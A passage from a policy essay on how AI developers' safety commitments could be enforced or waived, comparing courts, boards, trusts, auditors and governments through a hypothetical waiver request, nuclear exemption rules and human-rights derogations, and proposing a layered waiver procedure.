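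Courts generally release a party from a promise when a government order makes keeping it illegal, so that excuse would probably work for an AI developer. If the Defense Department had compelled Anthropic by law to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons, a customer would have had little chance of winning a suit against the company for obeying.

### A lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Huamani, the subscribers claim that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for a coordinated slowdown, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of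 Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, but they say it is illegal for these companies to agree to slow down together. If the companies now honour a safety commitment by slowing down together, a court could penalise them for it, and successful antitrust plaintiffs receive three times their losses.

A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members. The society argued that cheap work would produce unsafe buildings, but the Court held that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. The plaintiffs would struggle to prove that the companies had an agreement. In 2007 the Court ruled that parallel behaviour isn't enough by itself, and praising a rival's essay is not a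 promise to follow it.

The suit could also give developers a new reason to ask for waivers. A company that wants to leave a joint pause could say that its lawyers consider the pause illegal. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wrote that the US government should mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Until it does, promises a company makes alone are the safest from antitrust law, but rivalry also puts them under the most strain.

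### How long courts take

A court's final judgment often comes too late to stop a release, but judges can act much faster when they have to.

| Case | What it measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| California's lead paint case | Filing in 2000 to first judgment in 2014 | About 14 years |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | First filing to verdict | Nearly 27 months |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Request for a temporary order to refusal | 95 days |
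| *Akorn v. Fresenius* (Delaware, 2018) | Filing to judgment after a full trial | 161 days |
| *Twitter v. Musk* (Delaware, 2022) | Filing to scheduled trial | 97 days |
| Anthropic's case against the Defense Department | Filing to temporary order | 17 days |

The lead paint case, which also relied on public nuisance, suggests that California's suit against OpenAI may move too slowly. The paint manufacturers did not settle until 2019. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached its Critical threshold. Of the decisions in the table, only the temporary order for Anthropic was fast enough to have come before such a release.

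Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, can decide complex cases quickly through expedited trials. In *Akorn*, it took five months to decide whether the drug company Fresenius could abandon a $4.3 billion merger because the target's business had collapsed and its test data were unreliable. The case resembles a waiver dispute, since Fresenius was invoking an escape clause and claiming that circumstances had changed. The judge heard five days of evidence and ruled for Fresenius in a 246-page opinion. Five months is a long time in AI, but a developer seeking a waiver would, like Fresenius, be asking to be released from a duty, and it could be made to keep its safeguards while it waited.

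A preliminary injunction, which preserves the situation until trial, is the fastest remedy. To get one in federal court, a plaintiff must show that they will probably win the case and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a possibility of harm is not enough. This standard suits most disputes, but it could allow a waiver that made a catastrophe only slightly more likely, as could the test in Anthropic's draft bill. A private plaintiff may also have to post a bond to cover the developer's losses if the order proves wrong, and few could afford one for a major release.

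### Reviewing a process and reviewing a risk

Two US Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show what judges do well. In one, the car safety regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Court overturned that decision because the regulator had criticised the seatbelts without explaining why it didn't just require airbags. In the other, environmentalists challenged the nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would release no radiation. The Court upheld the regulator and told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

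A judge can check whether the reasons for a decision are coherent without deciding how dangerous the world is. A judge reviewing a waiver would check whether the developer had considered a narrower change, disclosed the evidence against the waiver and given a reason that matched what it did. Google's February 2025 blog post would have failed this review because it never mentioned the promise on weapons that Google had just dropped. Private companies don't currently owe the public such an explanation, but a statute or a court order could require one. Judges would also have less reason to defer to a developer than to an agency, since a developer has the technical knowledge but no duty to the public.

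Some cases would still depend on the risk itself, and judges can get help from experts with those. In 1996 a federal judge handling thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed four neutral scientists, who reported two years later that the evidence did not link implants to the diseases in question. The US antitrust case against Microsoft provides a quicker model. From 2002 a committee of three software experts checked whether the company was obeying the court's judgment. Microsoft paid them and chose one of them, but they could inspect its source code, and the plaintiffs could take any violation back to the judge. METR's staff at Anthropic have much of the same access, but no judge oversees the arrangement.

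### Courts on the four tests

Courts are the most independent of the six arbiters. Federal judges serve for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and courts usually assign cases at random. In March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Defense Department's action against Anthropic, which no auditor or trustee could have done.

Judges know less about AI than any other arbiter, but they are good at reading texts, testing witnesses and finding out who knew what. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but the trial produced the best public evidence on how often the company's safety committee has delayed a model. Courts are usually the slowest arbiters, and they can't start until someone sues.

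Developers can influence which cases judges hear, though they can't easily win over a judge who hears one of their cases and then moves on. An arbitration clause in a company's terms of service can send customers' disputes to a private tribunal. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that organisations that are often in court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent. Companies can also put pressure on lawmakers. After a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, the company moved its legal home to Texas. The following year Delaware, which depends heavily on fees from companies, made some shareholder lawsuits harder to win.

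### Whether liability makes developers promise less

If courts enforce safety commitments, developers may stop making them. The most careful developers have promised the most, so they would face the most lawsuits, while a company that promised nothing would have no promise to break. OpenAI's lawyers will have noticed Florida's use of the phrase "built with safety in mind", and may advise the company to write less about safety and to replace "will" with "aim to".

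There is evidence for this effect in securities law. In 1995 Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in a 2001 study that high-technology firms published more forecasts afterwards, which suggests that fear of liability had deterred some of them.

The same study suggests a remedy, since Congress encouraged forecasts without making it legal to lie. Courts could treat waivers similarly. A developer would not owe damages if it asked openly for a waiver, gave its real reasons and kept its safeguards until it had an answer, even if its original promise proved unwise. A developer could still owe damages if it dropped a safeguard secretly or kept advertising one it had dropped. The most cautious developers would then risk little by making specific commitments.

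A law such as SB 53 can also require large developers to make some promises, though it can't stop them from being vague. Liability would discourage some promises that developers never firmly intended to keep, and the public loses little when those disappear. Legislators are also less likely to put off a law when they know that a company has promised nothing.

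## One waiver request before all six judges, and ways to divide the decision

Courts, like the other five arbiters, would do some parts of the job well and others badly. A hypothetical waiver request shows how much this matters in a single case and whether several arbiters could share the work.

### The request

A developer has promised in its safety framework not to deploy a new model until its safeguards against biological misuse pass an outside laboratory's tests. The laboratory needs eight more weeks, until 26 April. On 1 March a rival releases a model of similar ability without such safeguards, and the developer asks to be excused from its promise by 22 March. It argues that terrorists can already use the rival's model, so waiting protects nobody. Its own staff have tested the safeguards and believe they work. Each week of waiting costs $50 million in sales, so a waiver on 22 March would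 let it deploy five weeks sooner and be worth $250 million.

The argument has a gap because the rival might add safeguards or withdraw its model within days. If the developer's own safeguards then turned out to be weak, terrorists would want the developer's model instead.

This comparison assumes that each judge has only the powers it has today. The developer's executives could decide in an afternoon. They can see every test of their own model, but they have access only to the public version of the rival's model. Customers, investors and staff who own shares would all want the model released. The executives would probably grant the waiver, since they requested it.

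A board's safety committee, such as OpenAI's, might need ten days to read the executives' report, question staff and vote. It could block the release, or allow it only for vetted customers until the laboratory finished. But executives would choose most of its evidence, and staff and investors could turn against directors who cost the company $250 million. The committee would probably agree to a limited release.

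Trustees like Anthropic's would lose nothing by refusing the waiver. Because the developer's argument depends on marginal risk, the trustees could withhold approval until the board changed the rule that requires it. But they would know little beyond what the company told them, and an outside review could take 30 days, longer than the developer wants to wait. Cautious trustees would refuse until they had the review.

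An auditor working inside the company could examine the developer's model closely and put the same dangerous questions to the rival's public model. A proper comparison might take two or three weeks. The auditor would probably confirm that the rival's model was available and unprotected, but add that nobody yet knew whether the developer's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. The auditor couldn't order the developer to do anything, and the developer could redact the report and decline to invite the auditor back.

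No government body in the United States or the EU has a procedure for granting such a waiver. The European Commission could demand documents about both models and restrict either one in the EU. The US administration could probably stop the release within days, as it did with other models in June 2026, but its decision might depend on whether it wanted the model for itself or was quarrelling with the company. If the developer broke its own framework, California could sue for a fine of up to $1 million, less than four hours' worth of the sales at stake.

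A court would get involved only if someone with a right to sue brought a case, perhaps California's attorney general or a customer whose contract repeated the promise. A judge could make the developer hand over its internal test results. The developer knew it had rivals when it made the promise, so the judge probably wouldn't excuse it from keeping its word. But the judge might refuse to block the release before a trial, because nobody could show that the release would probably cause harm. The developer could then go ahead with the release and argue about penalties later.

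| Arbiter | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Resistance to capture | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Excellent on its own model, weak on the rival's | Hours | None, since it judges itself | Release |
| Board committee | Low | Depends on executives' papers | About 10 days | Low | A block, a delay or a limited release |
| Mission trust | Fairly high | Low without outside help | Days, or a month with a review | Moderate | A block, until the board changes the rule |
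| Auditor | Moderate | High on both models | 2–3 weeks | Low while the developer invites it | Nothing |
| Government | High towards the developer, low towards politicians | Varies widely | Days to months | Moderate | Restrictions in the EU, a small fine in California |
| Court | Very high | Low on AI, high on the wording of promises | About 3 weeks at best, usually far longer | High | A temporary ban, disclosure or penalties |

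The developer chose the three-week deadline, which favours the arbiters closest to the developer. An arbiter who accepted the deadline without question would already have given up some independence.

### A rumour, and a permanent change

Now suppose the rival never released its model, and a news site mistook a trial with 40 customers for a public launch. An auditor would soon discover the mistake, because it would try to use the model and fail. A regulator could ask the rival, and a judge would expect the developer to prove its claim. The developer's own staff could check just as easily, but they have less reason to doubt news that helps their case. Directors and trustees would probably learn the truth only if they asked someone outside the company to check.

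A false rumour could also become true. If the developer released its model because of the rumour, the rival could cite that release as a reason to drop its own safeguards. Each company could then truthfully cite the other's conduct as its excuse.

In another version of the case, the rival's release is real but the developer wants to delete its promise for good. Its evidence doesn't support this, since one rival's conduct in March is weak evidence of whether outside tests will be worthwhile next year. The decision also doesn't have to be made within three weeks, so slow arbiters lose their main disadvantage. The question becomes less technical too, because it concerns how much risk the public should accept over several years.

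| Arbiter | The release is real | The release is a rumour | The developer wants a permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Grants the waiver | Grants it, unless staff check | Grants it where executives control the policy |
| Board committee | Allows a limited release | The same, unless it asks for proof | Could go either way, but Anthropic's board approved a similar change |
| Mission trust | Refuses until it has a review | Refuses, and the review exposes the rumour | Can only advise, if its powers are like those of Anthropic's trust |
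| Auditor | Confirms the release but not the safeguards | Reports that the claim is false | Has less to test |
| Government | Hard to predict | Refuses, if it asks the rival | A legislature could decide, with time for debate |
| Court | Doesn't excuse the developer, but may not stop it | The same, with possible liability for a false statement | Can check the reasons if a law requires them |

The rumour matters most to arbiters who can investigate outside the company. The request for a permanent change matters most to the trust, which loses its veto, and to the auditor, whose tests no longer settle much.

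### Exemptions for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been deciding for decades whether to excuse companies from safety rules. Its main exemption rule is known as 10 CFR 50.12, and eCFR's *Specific exemptions* gives the text as of July 2026. An exemption must be lawful, consistent with national defence and security, and free of "undue risk to the public health and safety". The NRC must also find at least one of six special circumstances:

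- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cause undue hardship, or cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule or than similar companies pay.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The exemption is temporary, and the company has tried in good faith to comply.
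- Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, puts an exemption in the public interest.

These resemble the reasons that AI developers give, but under the NRC's rule none of them can excuse an undue risk. The developer in the invented case could claim hardship or say that waiting serves no purpose. It would still have to show that releasing the model was safe, and the unfinished test was supposed to provide much of that evidence. If a company relies only on the last, open-ended circumstance, the agency's most senior staff official must consult the commissioners before granting the exemption.

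Under the NRC's staff instructions (2020), a project manager checks whether an exemption request meets the conditions, technical specialists assess it, and the agency's lawyers must agree to the result. The commissioners decide on exemptions that would make a plant's emergency plan less effective. The NRC normally publishes the whole exemption, with enough explanation for a reader who knows nothing about the request to understand it. It must explain a refusal to the company in as much detail.

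No reliable figure exists for how often requests succeed. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, said that the NRC had granted more than 900 exemptions from its fire rules by 2001, or about nine per reactor, but had no central database of them. Refusals are even harder to count, because a company facing one can agree with the NRC to withdraw its request. The NRC does sometimes refuse many requests at once. In early 2012 it rejected most of the fire safety exemptions requested by the Indian Point plant near New York City, as an NRC spokesman confirmed to the radio station WAMC. The state's attorney general put the number of requests at more than 100, according to Legal Newsline.

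The large number of exemptions doesn't prove that the NRC was lenient. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Fire Protection* explains that companies had already built or nearly finished about half the country's plants when the fire rule arrived, so some would have had to rebuild for negligible gains in safety. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* agrees that most plants would have struggled to comply without numerous exemptions. In 2004 the NRC let plants follow a new rule based on their own fire risks instead. Similarly, if most AI developers need a waiver from the same commitment, it would be better to rewrite the commitment openly than to keep granting exceptions.

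The procedure can also be slow and closed to the public. In July 2006, Indian Point's operator asked for its third reactor to be exempted from a rule on one-hour fire barriers. The NRC granted the exemption 14 months later without publishing a draft for comment, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2013). When opponents sued, the NRC argued that an exemption gives nobody a right to a hearing. An appeals court upheld the exemption in January 2013 on every point except the lack of public involvement, as Justia's *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013) explains. The NRC then invited comments, more than five years after its decision, when they were least likely to change it. It left the exemptions in place, and a judge accepted this, according to Mid-Hudson News' *Judge upholds fire protection exemptions for Indian Point*.

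NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) describes a much faster procedure for temporary departures from a plant's licence. The procedure covers unexpected problems. For example, a broken pump would force a plant to shut down, but a sudden shutdown might be riskier than two more days of operation. The operator makes its case on a call, which the NRC prefers to record, and must show that any added risk is minimal. One accepted way to show this is that the chance of reactor core damage rises by no more than one in two million. NRC staff make their own estimate if time allows. The head of the regional office decides, but needs headquarters to agree.

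The operator must obey its licence while the NRC considers the request, even if the NRC doesn't decide in time. Each side has two working days to put its position in writing. Waivers should rarely last more than five days, and the NRC can end them early. An operator can't use the procedure for "operational expediency" or to get around an earlier refusal on the same issue. NRC's *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* adds that the departure from the licence is still a violation, and that the agency normally takes action over any earlier violations that led to it.

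The developer in the invented case would probably fail here too, because its main reason for hurrying is commercial. An AI arbiter also could not copy the numerical limit, because nobody can yet calculate, to within one in two million, how much risk releasing a model adds.

### Suspending rights in an emergency

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend ("derogate from") some of its obligations in an emergency. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), there must be a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state's measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with its other duties under international law. Even then, it may not use torture or slavery. It must also tell the Council of Europe, the organisation behind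 the convention, what it has done and why. Notice after 12 days was soon enough in one case, but three months was too late in another.

A state doesn't need permission to derogate, so there is no success rate to measure. Judges review its decision only if someone complains, and they usually, but not always, defer to the government on whether there is an emergency. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, found that no emergency justified the Greek military government's derogation. In 2021 the court found that Armenia had not shown that protests in its capital threatened the life of the nation.

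The court can also accept that there is an emergency but reject the government's response to it. Wallace (2020), in *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, describes how Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial after the attacks of 11 September 2001. British judges found the detention disproportionate, partly because it did nothing about British suspects, and the European court agreed in 2009.

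This arrangement resembles a developer's self-judging escape clause with court review added afterwards. The exceptions have tended to last. Wallace counted 45 derogations by September 2020, averaging 1,437 days, or almost four years. The longest, for Northern Ireland, ran for more than 30 years. Some emergency powers also outlast the derogation. When France ended its state of emergency in 2017, it moved many of the powers into ordinary law. Wallace blames the court's deference for some of this, and proposes regular reviews and sunset clauses, which end a measure on a fixed date.

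### Splitting the decision

A waiver procedure could borrow the best parts of both systems. The invented request might go through it like this:

1. On day 0 the developer submits its request and evidence. It keeps its promise while it waits.
2. On day 1 an overseeing body assigns an auditor at random and pays it from a fund to which every large developer contributes.
3. On day 8 the auditor reports whether the rival's model is available, whether it is comparable, and what tests the developer's safeguards have passed.
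4. On day 12 a standing panel of technical experts and members of the public decides whether those facts justify a waiver.
5. On day 14 a public official with legal authority grants or refuses a provisional waiver, and everyone involved publishes their reasons.
6. On day 44 the waiver expires, unless a fuller review has renewed it.

The auditor answers only the factual questions, so it needn't say how much danger the public should accept. The panel judges the risk but can't claim to speak for the public, so an official decides last. The official may refuse a waiver that the panel considers justified, but may not grant one that the panel has rejected. That second limit would help if the government itself wanted the promise broken. For promises like Anthropic's on surveillance, a court should take the official's place.

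Keeping the promise in force during the procedure gives the developer a reason to provide its evidence quickly, whereas suspending the promise would let it gain from delay. There should be an exception for real emergencies. US nuclear operators may depart from their licences without approval when they must act immediately to protect the public, and a developer could have a similar right if keeping a promise would endanger people.

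A provisional ruling is useful only if it can be reversed. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Provisional waivers should therefore never allow a developer to publish weights. In the invented case, the panel might let vetted customers use the model until the laboratory finished its work, on condition that the developer withdrew the model if the safeguards failed.

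If an exception expires automatically, the developer has to justify it again to keep it, and others don't have to campaign to end it. GAO found that staff at one nuclear plant had carried out temporary fire patrols for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. NRC guidance set no time limit on the patrols.

Published reasons would let later developers see which arguments had worked. If the overseeing body also published refusals and withdrawn requests, people could estimate how often waivers are justified, which was the main unknown in the earlier loss model. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would remove their reason to please the developer, as it was meant to do for pollution auditors in Gujarat.

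The invented case would come out differently in each version. If the rival's release were a rumour, the request would fail on day 8, before anyone had to argue about risk. A request to delete the promise permanently would not qualify for the fast procedure. Instead, the overseeing body would invite public comments and take several months to decide, and the old promise would stay in force until then. Outsiders should also be able to start the procedure, so that it covers unannounced breaches.

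Most of this would need legislation. Until then, a developer could adopt much of it by contract, with a mission trust taking the official's role. The contract would have to prevent the board from changing the rules once a request was under way.

### Objections to several layers

Several bodies may take longer than one and may reject too many justified requests. If three bodies must all approve a request, and each independently approves 80% of justified ones, only 51% of justified requests will succeed. Giving each body a separate question reduces this problem because none of them can reject the whole request out of general unease. Under the NRC's fast procedure, a regional office and headquarters can reach a joint decision within days. In the invented case, a 14-day procedure would cost the developer $100 million in sales, but the developer would have an answer a week before its deadline.

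Impatient governments can still remove layers of review. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes a presidential order of May 2025 that gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, partly to meet the order's licensing deadlines. The committee's chairman supported the change, and it may be a sensible use of scarce experts. But a waiver procedure would face similar pressure, so the law creating it should specify which requests must always go through every stage.

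Shared decisions can also leave nobody to blame. After a disaster, the auditor might say that it had only reported facts, the panel that it had trusted the auditor, and the official that the experts had agreed. A good remedy is for each body to publish and sign its own reasons, so that an investigator could find out whether the auditor had missed something, the panel had misjudged the risk or the official had ignored a warning. When executives decide everything in private, the public knows whom to blame but may never learn what went wrong.

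A more serious worry is that several captured bodies could look like several independent checks. Suppose each of three bodies wrongly approves 20% of unjustified requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve fewer than 1% of those requests. But if they all rely on a report by the developer, and it misleads all three in 15% of those cases, at least 15% of unjustified requests will succeed, and the public will believe that three bodies checked each one. The bodies therefore need different sources of evidence and funding as well as different members. The auditor should collect its own evidence, and the panel should be able to order a second audit. If that is too expensive, one well-protected arbiter would be better than three weak ones.

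Finally, the procedure binds only developers that have made promises. In the invented case, the careful developer waits and loses sales, while the rival that caused the problem loses nothing. If this happened often, careful developers might fall behind or stop making promises. The panel can take the rival's behaviour into account, so it needn't hold anyone to a promise that has become pointless. The panel would also stop developers from using false or exaggerated claims about each other as excuses. But it can't make the rival add safeguards. A legislature would have to do that by imposing the same minimum commitments on every large developer, and it would need other countries' help with developers outside its jurisdiction.
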